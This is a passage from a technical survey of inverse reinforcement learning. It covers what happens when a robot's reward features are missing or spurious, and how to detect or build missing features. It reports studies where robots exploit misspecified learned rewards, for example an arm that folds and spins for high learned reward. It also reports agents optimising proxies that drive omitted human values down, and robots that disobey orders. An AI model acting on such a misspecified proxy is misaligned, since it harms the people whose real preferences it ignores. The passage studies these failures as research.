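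*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls specifying the complete feature set "challenging and often unrealistic". It defines a separate version of the problem in which the feature set is incomplete and the learner has to find the missing features as well as the reward.

Even with a complete list of features, the demonstrations may not contain enough information to identify the correct weights. Suppose the engineer replaces "distance to the laptop" with two features, one for laptops and one for all electronics. Some choice of weights now describes the person's preferences correctly. But if the laptop was the only electronic device in the demonstrations, the two features always had the same value, so the robot can't determine which one the person cares about.

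In the three-path example, suppose the list also has a feature for passing over a phone charger, and the charger always lies beside the laptop, under A and B. People don't care about the charger. The choices from both scenes determine only the sum of the two weights, 4.16, and a learner that breaks ties by minimising the sum of squared weights will give 2.08 to each. If someone then leaves the laptop on the table without the charger, the robot rates B and C as equally good, while people still choose C eight times as often as B.

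With ten irrelevant objects that always lie beside the laptop, the laptop's weight falls to 0.38. When the laptop is there alone, B has a higher reward than C, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. The feature list already contained the right feature, and unlimited demonstrations with the same objects in the same places would have given the same result.

A spurious feature rarely matches a relevant one perfectly, so more varied data gradually separates them. The number of demonstrations this takes grows with the number of features. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which greatly overstates how many demonstrations are needed in practice, going from 15 features to 2,450 raises the requirement about 290-fold.

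In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how irrelevant inputs affect learning. A robot arm handed over a mug of coffee, and 19 numbers described the positions of the arm, table, laptop and person and the orientation of the arm's hand. Each demonstration came with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marked which of the 19 numbers mattered for the instruction, and training penalised the learned reward for changing when the other numbers changed. A network that received the same instructions without the marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do comparably well. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious correlations. Both learners used neural networks on raw measurements, so the figure may not apply to a weighted sum of features.

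Large amounts of data don't always remove the effect either. Tien and colleagues trained a network on 52,326 labelled comparisons for a simulated arm that had to reach a target. The inputs included everything relevant, along with joint angles and speeds that had no effect on the true reward. The network picked the better trajectory in 97% of comparisons it had not seen before. Yet a robot trained on its reward reached the target in only 10% of runs, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. Faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin, which received a very high learned reward.

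The reaching robot's performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs the researchers removed. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which is relevant to the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs is therefore useful, but it doesn't protect against coincidental correlations involving relevant ones.

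A learner can also have all the raw measurements it needs and still lack the right features. In a third task, the robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm by touching the right place, moving the point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to detect a successful scratch, but the robot succeeded in only about 1% of runs. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added one feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch.

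A long list of features can work well when the data are plentiful and varied enough, as with Ziebart and colleagues' 22 road features and many taxi trips. But a person teaching a household robot may give only a handful of demonstrations in one room. The robots in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* were closer to this situation, and several methods got worse over successive corrections as irrelevant features built up.

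A larger set of possible rewards also makes mistakes harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues point out that when a robot can represent many rewards, one of them will often fit a demonstration reasonably well by accident. The robot may then treat whatever that reward doesn't explain as ordinary human imprecision, even though the person was demonstrating something that none of its features measures.

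## How large the loss from a missing feature can be

Abbeel and Ng discuss missing features in a brief remark. Suppose the true reward is

R*(s) = w* · φ(s) + ε(s)

where ε(s) is the *residual*, the part of the reward that the features can't express. Their method then does worse than the expert by at most O(‖ε‖∞). Here ‖ε‖∞ is the size of the largest residual in any state, and O(·) hides a constant factor. They call this a "graceful degradation of performance".

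The reasoning is short. Suppose the robot matches the person's feature expectations closely enough that the weighted-sum part of its reward falls short by at most η. At each step, the residual can add at most ‖ε‖∞ to the person's reward and subtract as much from the robot's. The discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

loss ≤ η + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

Abbeel and Ng keep rewards between −1 and 1, so the values of two policies can differ by at most 2/(1 − γ). The robot loses at most 1% of that range to the residual if the residual never exceeds 0.01, but the upper bound on the loss rises to half the range if the residual can reach 0.5.

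In the three-path example, the residual is 0 on the clear table. With the laptop there, the residual on paths A and B is 4.16, twice the difference in reward between the best and worst paths on the clear table. Changing the weights can't remove the residual from both scenes, because the robot has to give B the same reward in each, while B's true rewards differ by 4.16. The residual is therefore at least 2.08 in one scene or the other.

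The remark also applies only to scenes where people gave demonstrations. A robot that learned on the clear table and then encounters the laptop has no demonstrations to match in the new scene. It takes path B, which has a true reward of −10.92, when path C would have given −8.84. The loss of 2.08 is half the difference in true reward between the best and worst paths in that scene.

Whether a residual counts as small depends on how much reward the robot can earn. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an extreme case, although the error there is in the learned reward and not in the list of features. In its example, an agent can earn a large reward M at its final goal, but going there commits it to a very long time in an ordinary state. The learned reward for an intermediate goal is M/20, while the true reward is −1. An agent that maximises the average learned reward stays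 at the intermediate goal and gets a true reward of −1 at every step. The error is about a twentieth of the largest reward, but it is larger than the average reward the agent could earn by pursuing the final goal.

### Teaching risk

The residual depends on the scene. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, instead measured how much of the person's weight vector the learner can't see. They describe the learner's view with a matrix A, which turns the true features φ(s) into the features the learner observes, Aφ(s). The matrix may drop some features or mix them together. A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in the true features that the learner can't detect. With the true weights w* scaled to length 1, the *teaching risk* is

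ρ(A; w*) = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

This is the length of w*'s projection onto the directions the learner can't observe. It is 0 if those directions don't affect the reward and 1 if the reward depends only on them.

Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations perfectly in the features it observes. If μ_T and μ_L are the teacher's and learner's expectations in the true features, then

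|w* · (μ_T − μ_L)| ≤ ρ · ‖μ_T − μ_L‖

If the match is only accurate to within ε, the gap is less than ε/σ(A) + ρ · D. D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a vector perpendicular to all the undetectable ones.

For the coffee robot, the true weights have sizes 1.04, 1.56 and 4.16, and the robot can't see the third feature. The weight vector has length 4.56, so the teaching risk is 4.16/4.56 ≈ 0.91. Suppose another path, E, had the same length and height as B but went round the laptop. The robot couldn't tell B from E, but their true rewards would differ by 4.16, or 0.91 in scaled units, so the bound is exact in this case.

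The teaching risk is 0.91 even on the clear table, where the missing feature does no harm. No path there goes over a laptop, so policies can't differ in that feature. The teaching risk also depends on units. Recording length in units ten times as large multiplies the weight on length by ten and lowers the teaching risk to 0.37, although the person's wishes haven't changed. A value of the teaching risk ρ therefore means little without the distance that multiplies it.

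Haug and colleagues use a corridor of five cells to show that a learner can do badly even when the teacher demonstrates the best policy. The rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can sense only whether it is in the middle cell. The teaching risk is 1. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. A learner that does the same at the left-hand end visits the middle cell equally often, so it perfectly matches the demonstration on the one feature it can sense while collecting negative rewards. The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy that moves between the middle cell and the fourth. The learner may still choose the mirror image, but it then moves between the middle cell and the second and loses less reward.

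Haug and colleagues also tested learners with random views of a 20 by 20 grid that had 100 true features. Performance varied less when the teaching risk was lower. But learners often did well even when the risk was high, so the bound was much too pessimistic in most cases. Calculating the risk requires the true weights, which the teacher may know but the learner doesn't.

One of their theorems implies that with any teaching risk above zero, the truly best policy looks suboptimal to the learner under every possible set of weights. They prove this for sets of feature expectations with a smooth boundary. The theorem doesn't cover the laptop scene, because the three paths form a triangle, which has corners. There, the weights w₁ = −1.04 and w₂ = 0.52 do make C look best.

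### When the loss has no limit

The losses discussed so far are bounded because features and rewards stay within a fixed range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when losses have no such bound. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. The robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing it as far as the constraint allows.

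If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's reward ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources for something its reward includes.

This needn't be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes true utility down to any level u, however low, under two conditions:

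- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u and on the robot's reward.

The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every incomplete reward of this kind. It holds, for example, when costs and benefits add up separately across attributes, extra resources always cost at least some minimum amount, and each attribute's benefit per unit of resource falls steadily toward 0 as the attribute increases.

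Suppose a robot must divide its time between speed and care, so that speed + care can't exceed 0, and the person's utility is 2 − exp(−speed) − exp(−care). The robot's reward includes only speed.

| Speed | Care | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 |

At first the person gains, because the robot was too slow. Past the balanced point, each further increase in speed helps less and does more harm. If care couldn't fall below −1, the robot would stop at a utility of −1.1, no worse than where it started.

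The paper's example, a system that recommends content, has a limit of this kind. Its utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement reaches 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that utility rises at first and ends below its starting level, whichever two attributes the system optimises. But it falls no lower than 14.1, because a negative diversity score, once squared, would use up resources too.

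The theorem's conditions fit the coffee robot poorly. A path either crosses the laptop or doesn't, so the penalty can't exceed 4.16. Attributes also compete less often in robotics than in the model. Avoiding a laptop lengthens the path, but a robot whose reward omits the radio's volume usually gains nothing by changing it. The theorem is more relevant to systems that optimise one measure for a long time and can keep making something else worse.

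Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid the decline. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, any gain in its reward is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the list with the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This works if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly between updates. Combining the two approaches leads to the best possible state, provided the person includes both the most and the least valuable attributes each time. In practice, it is hard to keep a large set of unlisted attributes unchanged.

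### Counting surprises

Even a limited loss adds up if the robot makes the same mistake every day. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore counts the tasks in which a robot surprises a person. The person has preferences that stay the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other road users, and each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person provides a demonstration only if that policy is worse than the best one by more than ε.

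Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every set of weights that might be correct:

1. Plan with the weights at the centre of the ellipsoid.
2. If the person is surprised, compare the demonstration with the robot's plan.
3. Discard the weights, half of the ellipsoid, that favour the plan over the demonstration by more than the centre does.
4. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and continue.

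Each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid, and the true weights always stay inside it. With d features, the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

however long the series is and whoever picks the tasks. For ε = 0.1 in the paper's normalised units, that is 101 surprises with three features and about 5,300 with 22. These are worst-case figures, but Amin, Jiang and Singh also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm into a number of surprises proportional to d · log(1/ε). A robot that designs its own tasks learns much faster. In a setting with a separate reward for each state, it can halve the range of every reward with each demonstration, so four demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.1.

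The limit on surprises holds only if the list of features is complete. Suppose the tasks alternate between the clear table and the table with the laptop. A robot that sees only length and height has to rank the paths identically in both scenes, but the person wants B in one and C in the other. If ε is small enough for the difference to count, the robot surprises the person at least once in every two tasks, so the number of surprises grows without limit.

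### Moving a reward to a new environment

A robot with a complete list of features can also lose reward when its environment changes, because the demonstrations may have left some weights undetermined. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate this loss from ordinary sampling error. They assume known features, a true reward that is a weighted sum of them, and a noisily rational expert whose rationality coefficient is also known. The robot chooses which of several training environments to see demonstrated next. Its loss in a new environment P is then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

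O(d* · d_U / N) + O(g(P) · B²)

N is the number of demonstrations, and d_U is the number of independent directions in the weights that the training environments reveal. The factor d* also grows with d_U and allows for noise in the demonstrations. B is the largest possible length of the weight vector. g(P) measures how strongly good behaviour in P depends on directions that no training environment reveals. More demonstrations shrink the first part of the loss but not the second.

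Adding a training scene with a laptop would remove the second part of the loss for a coffee robot that has a laptop feature but was trained only on the clear table. It wouldn't help a robot without the feature, because that robot has no w₃ to learn.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on small simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. Every state and action had its own feature, so none was missing. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments. The figures below come from training sets of ten environments each, and the sets varied in how much their environments differed.

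| Method | Worst loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Infer a reward from one environment | 0.244 |
| Clone the expert's behaviour in one environment | 0.200 |
| Infer a reward, taking ten environments in turn | 0.196 |
| Infer a reward, always choosing the most informative environment | 0.126 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than simply copying the expert. This is some evidence against the view that the reward is the most transferable description of a task, at least when all the demonstrations come from one environment. In a separate test with mazes, the robot often asked for demonstrations in mazes whose goals were all out of reach. These less obvious choices were informative because the expert wandered at random there, which showed that no reachable cell was better than another.

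Better estimation can also reduce the loss. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares learning a reward first and then planning with it against solving both problems together. The joint method is less sensitive to errors in the first stage, but with unlimited data the two methods give the same answer. Both require the old and new environments to have the same states and reward function.

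Other recent work on misspecification studies errors other than missing features. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) assumes the true reward is in the class the learner searches. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines wrong assumptions about how people's behaviour follows from their preferences.

### What caution costs

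If the training scenes leave a weight undetermined, the robot can take that uncertainty into account when it plans. For the lava experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that an engineer with true weights w* is more likely to write a reward w̃ if it works well in the training scene:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average feature counts the robot would produce in the training scene by planning with w̃. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w*. In one approximation, the robot acts as though it had seen β demonstrations with counts φ̃.

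The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the researchers measured the share of runs that touched lava. In the version with 50 raw measurements per cell, they fitted a reward to 1,000 terrain examples, using values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In a preliminary comparison, the cautious robot did better when it assumed the worst weights separately at each step than when it assumed one worst set for the whole path. A limited sample of weights may not include a single set that is bad for every kind of terrain.

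The three-path example shows how much reward caution can lose. Suppose the robot has a feature for passing over an unfamiliar object, and the object's weight could be anything from −5 to 5. A cautious robot takes C, which is worth −8.84, because B is worth −11.76 in the worst case. If the object is a laptop, this detour raises the reward by 2.08. If it is a coaster and nobody minds the robot passing over it, the detour lowers the reward by 2.08. If these are the only two kinds of object, caution raises the average reward when more than half of the new objects are like the laptop. If passing over the object were worth 5 to the person, the detour would lower the reward by 7.08. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) measures this loss as the best possible reward minus the cautious planner's reward.

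Worst-case planning also depends on how an engineer encodes the features. Suppose the feature equals 1 for a path that avoids the object and 0 for a path over it. This encoding contains the same information, but the uncertain weight now applies to C, whose worst case falls to −13.84. The cautious robot therefore takes B and carries the coffee over the laptop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several reference points for the features. Subtracting the average feature counts from training worked best. It also fixes this example, because every path on the clear table avoids the object.

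They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless some set of weights comes reasonably close to the true reward. A coffee robot with no feature for the laptop has no uncertain weight to be cautious about. After it learns on the clear table, nearly all the weights it samples for length and height favour B, however many it samples, so it carries the coffee over the laptop.

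## How a learner can tell that a feature is missing

Sampling many sets of weights, as the cautious robot did, can show which are more likely, but it can't show that all of them are wrong. Bobu and colleagues test for this by treating the rationality coefficient β as another unknown. The estimate of β is high if some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look consistent, and low if the behaviour looks close to random under every set. The robot takes a low β as a sign that its features don't explain what the person is doing.

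In the three-path example, suppose the robot keeps the weights it learned on the clear table, w₁ = 1.04 and w₂ = 1.56, and estimates only β from new choices. The best β makes the model's average reward equal the average reward of the paths people chose. At β = 0 the model predicts random choices, which average −8.15, and the predicted average rises with β. People's choices on the clear table average −7.18, which the model matches exactly at β = 1. With the laptop there, most people take C, and the chosen paths average −8.61 under the robot's reward. This is below the average for random choices, so any β above 0 fits worse than 0, and the estimate falls to the minimum, 0.

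### Estimating β from demonstrations

Usually the robot has to learn the weights at the same time. Bobu and colleagues keep a joint belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every combination of weights and β, and update it after each demonstration τ:

P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β θ · Φ(τ)) / Σ exp(β θ · Φ(τ′))

b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) · b_old(θ, β)

The sum runs over all possible trajectories τ′. Every weight vector has length 1, so that the robot can estimate β separately. With three features, the procedure is:

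1. List 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and start with all combinations equally likely.
2. Generate 1,500 varied trajectories to stand in for all possible ones.
3. After each demonstration, update the probability of every combination.
4. Raise a flag if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every weight vector.

The robot can respond to a flag by asking the person what they meant or by ignoring the demonstration. Even without a flag, a demonstration the robot can't explain hardly changes its belief about the weights, because when β is near 0, all the weight vectors make the demonstration about equally probable.

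Bobu and colleagues tested this on the 12 people who guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table. When people tried to avoid the laptop, which was on the robot's list of features, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, no weights stood out and the lowest values of β were most probable. Pooling all 12 demonstrations made this result clearer.

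The test worked less well for a feature that the robot had but people understood differently. The engineers had defined closeness to the table as a sum over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration dropped straight to the table and stayed just above it. Most people instead lowered the arm gradually. A single gradual demonstration looked noisy and didn't clearly identify the feature, but all 12 demonstrations together did.

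### Estimating β from a push

Updating a full joint belief is too slow while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues instead measure how much of the push was wasted, as far as the robot's features can tell. The robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed its feature counts as much as the actual push u did. The estimate of β is then

β̂ = n / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

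where n is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much people are assumed to mind effort.

Suppose height is the only feature, a push can go down or sideways (so n = 2), and λ = 1. If someone pushes 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways, the smallest push with the same effect on height is 1 unit down, and β̂ = 2/(2 × 0.04) = 25. If they push 1 unit down and 3 sideways, β̂ = 2/(2 × 9) ≈ 0.11. The large sideways push doesn't change height, the only feature the robot measures, so the person probably had another reason for pushing.

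The robot then updates its weights by a reduced amount:

θ_new = θ_old + α · p · ΔΦ, where ΔΦ = Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R)

Here p is the probability that the robot's features explain the push:

p = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

Γ₁ = P(explained | β̂) · exp(θ · ΔΦ)

Γ₀ = P(unexplained | β̂) · (ν/π)^(k/2) · exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

Under Γ₀, the change in the k feature counts is random noise, and ν sets how small that noise usually is. Because p depends on the new weights, the robot must solve the equation numerically. With p = 1, the equation is the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues. In the earlier example, a full update after one push made the robot switch from path A to path B. With p = 0.1, w₁ would move only from 1 to 0.98 and w₂ from 0.2 to 0.24, and the robot would stay on A.

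To find out how β̂ relates to p, Bobu and colleagues needed pushes whose purpose they knew. They asked 12 more people to correct one thing each time, such as the cup's angle, and then recalculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature people were correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The method depends on this calibration, which they had no way to automate.

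They used the resulting curves in the user study described earlier, in which people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the relevant feature was missing, reduced updates did less harm than full ones (p = 0.001) and made the weights shift less along the way (p = 0.0025). But people didn't rate the robot with reduced updates significantly higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push meant to level the cup still hasn't learned to keep it level.

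### Handing control back

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a test that doesn't estimate β. In each round, a simulated robot receives an order and can either obey or do what it thinks the person would really prefer. If the robot has the right features, following its estimate of the person's preferences eventually earns more reward than obeying, because people sometimes give poor orders. This policy can do worse than obeying when features are missing.

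The test works because some actions can't be best under any weights. With ten actions and one feature, for example, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks whether each order would be best under some weighting of its features. If too many orders fail the check, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot earned more reward than a robot without the check when features were missing, and as much when none were.

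The check can fail to detect a missing feature when there are few options. Each of the three paths in the coffee example is best under some weights, so no choice among them would fail the check. Careless orders can also fail the check even when the feature list is complete.

Milli and colleagues also found that irrelevant extra features did far less harm than missing ones, and they recommended including more features when in doubt. But their simulation drew every feature independently, so it didn't test features that always occur together, like the phone charger and the laptop beside it.

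*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies the confidence test to a robot that helps a person steer towards a goal. When none of the robot's known goals explains the person's input, the robot gives back control, observes the task and adds the new goal to its list.

### When a known feature is in the wrong place

A push can also have a low β̂ because the robot has the right feature but ties it to the wrong place. If the laptop never moved during training, the robot may have learned to avoid one spot on the table. When someone moves the laptop and pushes the cup away from its new position, the push doesn't change any feature count. A robot that learned a new feature every time this happened would accumulate near-duplicates, which make spurious correlations more likely.

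Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, check for this before concluding that a feature is missing:

1. Measure how far each object has moved since training.
2. When a push has a low β̂, shift both the planned trajectory and the bent one back to where the object used to be.
3. For each feature, find the smallest push that would have had the same effect there, and recalculate β̂.
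4. If a feature now explains the push, move that feature to the object's new position.
5. If none does, conclude that a feature is missing and ask the person to teach it.

In one simulation, a robot had one feature for a laptop and one for a vase, but didn't know which belonged to which object. Near the laptop's new position, both feature counts were 0 before and after a push. When the robot shifted the trajectories back to the laptop's old position, the push lowered the laptop feature count from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature count at 0. The laptop feature therefore explained the push, so the robot moved that feature to the laptop's new position.

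This is one worked example with no human participants. The method assumes that each push concerns a single feature, and someone has to choose the threshold below which β̂ counts as low. If the robot doesn't know which object has moved, Lourenço and colleagues suggest trying each possible displacement in turn, but each extra attempt raises the chance that a feature will match by coincidence.

### When people neglect a known feature

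In Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, which Merker and colleagues published in May 2026, the robot looks for known features that vary too much between demonstrations. It judges this by comparing each feature's variance with the variance in simulated demonstrations where that feature did or didn't matter. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variances and asks about them by name: "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop."

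When the robot learns from the answers, it assumes that the new demonstrations are informative mainly about the named features and that the original demonstrations are informative mainly about the other features.

In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that ignored one of four relevant features, followed by up to five more. Asking about the features the method had flagged worked better than asking about random ones, whichever feature was neglected. The advantage varied more when two features were neglected. The researchers also added four irrelevant features, the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and had a language model remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. The method then did at least as well as random questions in every case. However, if a person has an unusual concern, this filter will keep the robot from ever asking about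 it.

The study with a real Franka arm, in which naming the feature raised normalized reward by 0.021, also tested a third kind of request, in which the robot carried out the task based on what it had learned so far before asking for demonstrations. With this request, normalized reward fell by 0.016. People who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

Much of the benefit of naming the feature came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all features equally in every demonstration, reward fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When they assumed in all three conditions that people had focused on the neglected feature, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But in practice, the robot can justify that assumption only if it has told people what to focus on.

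The wording of the question also led to inconsistent responses. Some people kept the cup as far from the laptop as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and ended up with the cup closer than before. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five of the 12 people preferred hearing the explanation, and five preferred watching the robot first.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, in which people choose the better of two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features and discards the rest. It then picks the comparisons that should tell it most about the weights it is unsure of. In simulation, reward after five questions was 13.0% higher than with a standard method that kept everything learned from the demonstrations. But if the robot wrongly flagged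 a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started out worse. In the paper's study with 12 people, the targeted questions and the explanations both helped, but the researchers again told the robot which features people had neglected.

Neither version can find a feature that isn't on the list. In the three-path example, the variance of path length is 0.49 both on the clear table and with the laptop there, compared with 1.56 for random choices. The variance of height falls from 0.36 to 0.05. People seem to be controlling both features well, so the robot has no reason to ask a question.

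### Mistaking noise for a missing feature, and the reverse

In the three-path example, the best β is 0 when people avoid the laptop. It would also be 0 if people paid no attention and took each path a third of the time. The choices differ, since people avoiding the laptop take C 88% of the time and careless people take it 33% of the time, but a learner can't tell the two cases apart from β alone. A single push or demonstration doesn't provide a pattern of choices to examine either.

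This confusion is fairly harmless if the robot only needs to avoid learning the wrong thing. Reducing the update makes sense whether the person was careless, bumped into the arm or cared about something the robot can't measure. The confusion does more harm when a low β triggers a request for a new feature, because the robot may then add one that nobody cares about.

A wrong model of how people choose can also lower β. Suppose the clear table has ten almost identical versions of path B, and people treat them as one option, so they still take some version of B 80% of the time. Someone choosing at random among the 12 paths would take a version of B 83% of the time. The best-fitting β is therefore 0, although the feature list is complete and people's preferences haven't changed. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong feature set from a wrong model of the person.

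*LESS is More* (2020) replaces the noisily rational model with one that accounts for the similarity between options. In one simulation, the robot lacked two features that affected which trajectories people considered similar, but not the reward. The new model still inferred people's preferences significantly better than the noisily rational model. The test favoured the new model, because the simulated people followed it by design.

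The opposite error is also possible, where β stays high even though a feature is missing. In the laptop scene, β was 0 because the old weights were held fixed. If the robot refits them, w₁ = −1.04 and w₂ = 0.52 fit the choices perfectly. With the weights scaled to length 1, β is then 1.16, compared with 1.87 on the clear table. Ruling out negative weights, as Bobu and colleagues did for demonstrations, doesn't help here, because the robot then concludes that people care only about height, and β is 1.79.

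Keeping the old weights fixed would reveal the missing laptop feature, but it would also wrongly indicate a missing feature when someone empties the cup, which requires only a new weight on tilt. More varied scenes help distinguish a missing feature from a changed weight, because weights that fit one scene by coincidence tend to fail in another. When the robot fits one set of weights to the clear table and the laptop scene together, β drops to 1.02, but a somewhat less careful person could produce the same value.

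Correctly detecting that a feature is missing doesn't identify the feature. People might avoid A and B just as strongly because of a wet patch or a sleeping cat, and with the old weights β would be 0 in both cases. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the first version of the β test, notes that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature too, but that a single correction provides very little data for doing so. Later methods get more information from feature traces, in which a person moves the robot's arm to show how the missing quantity changes, or from a language model. ALGAE uses a language model and tests the fit to decide when to stop adding features.

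## Building features from the demonstrations themselves

Abbeel and Ng left open the problem of constructing features automatically. Several groups have since tried to solve it using the same demonstrations from which the robot learns its weights. Their methods range from trees that combine simple yes-or-no tests to neural networks that take raw measurements as input. These methods can all learn how measurements combine into something a person cares about, but they can't recover information that the measurements leave out, such as whether a laptop is present when the robot measures only length and height.

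### Splitting states with a tree

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the engineer for a large collection of simple *component features*, many of which may be irrelevant. Their method, known as FIRL, joins these into features such as "low, short and not over the laptop". One round has four steps:

1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions the best ones and stays as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
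2. Fit a regression tree to those rewards. The tree repeatedly splits the states with component features, so that states in the same group have similar rewards.
3. Prune the tree. As *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it, FIRL keeps a smaller tree that fits almost as well.
4. Turn each remaining group into a feature that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, and start the next round with these features.

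In the three-path example, suppose each path is a single state and people always take the best one, which is B when the table is clear and C when the laptop is on it. The component features are "longer than 6", "higher than 2" and "over the laptop". The first round starts with no features built from these components, so step 1 finds the smallest rewards that put the chosen path ahead of the others by at least 1.

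| Scene | Path | Reward from step 1 | Group in the tree | Average reward in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear table | A | −0.33 | not over the laptop, high | −0.33 |
| Clear table | B | 0.67 | not over the laptop, low, short | 0.67 |
| Clear table | C | −0.33 | not over the laptop, low, long | 0.17 |
| Laptop present | A | −0.33 | over the laptop | −0.33 |
| Laptop present | B | −0.33 | over the laptop | −0.33 |
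| Laptop present | C | 0.67 | not over the laptop, low, long | 0.17 |

The four groups are already enough to make B best in the first scene and C best in the second. In the next round, rewards of 0, 1, 0 and −1 for the groups, in the order they first appear in the table, give the full margin of 1 in both scenes. The features express these rewards exactly, so the tree stops splitting.

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two drivers, one who avoided speeding in the right-hand lane and one who avoided speeding near police cars. For the first driver, FIRL mispredicted 22.9% of actions, compared with 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's method and 42.7% for random behaviour. FIRL's average speed was 2.31, close to the driver's 2.41, while Abbeel and Ng's method averaged 1.05. Another method that builds features exactly matched the driver's average speed when the researchers started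 it with a relevant speed feature, but it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane.

Levine and colleagues point out that a reward built from the constructed features can transfer to any new environment where the component features are well defined. Their videos show FIRL's policies on a new stretch of highway. A later comparison that measured transfer to new environments was less favourable to FIRL.

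### Smooth rewards

That comparison comes from Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), where they replaced the tree with a smooth function. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. For two states with feature values x and x′, the similarity is

k(x, x′) = c · exp(−½ Σₖ rₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

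Here c sets how widely rewards vary, and rₖ is the relevance of feature k. If a feature has a relevance of 2, a difference of 2 in its value cuts the similarity to 2% of its maximum. If its relevance is 0, states that differ only in that feature get the same reward.

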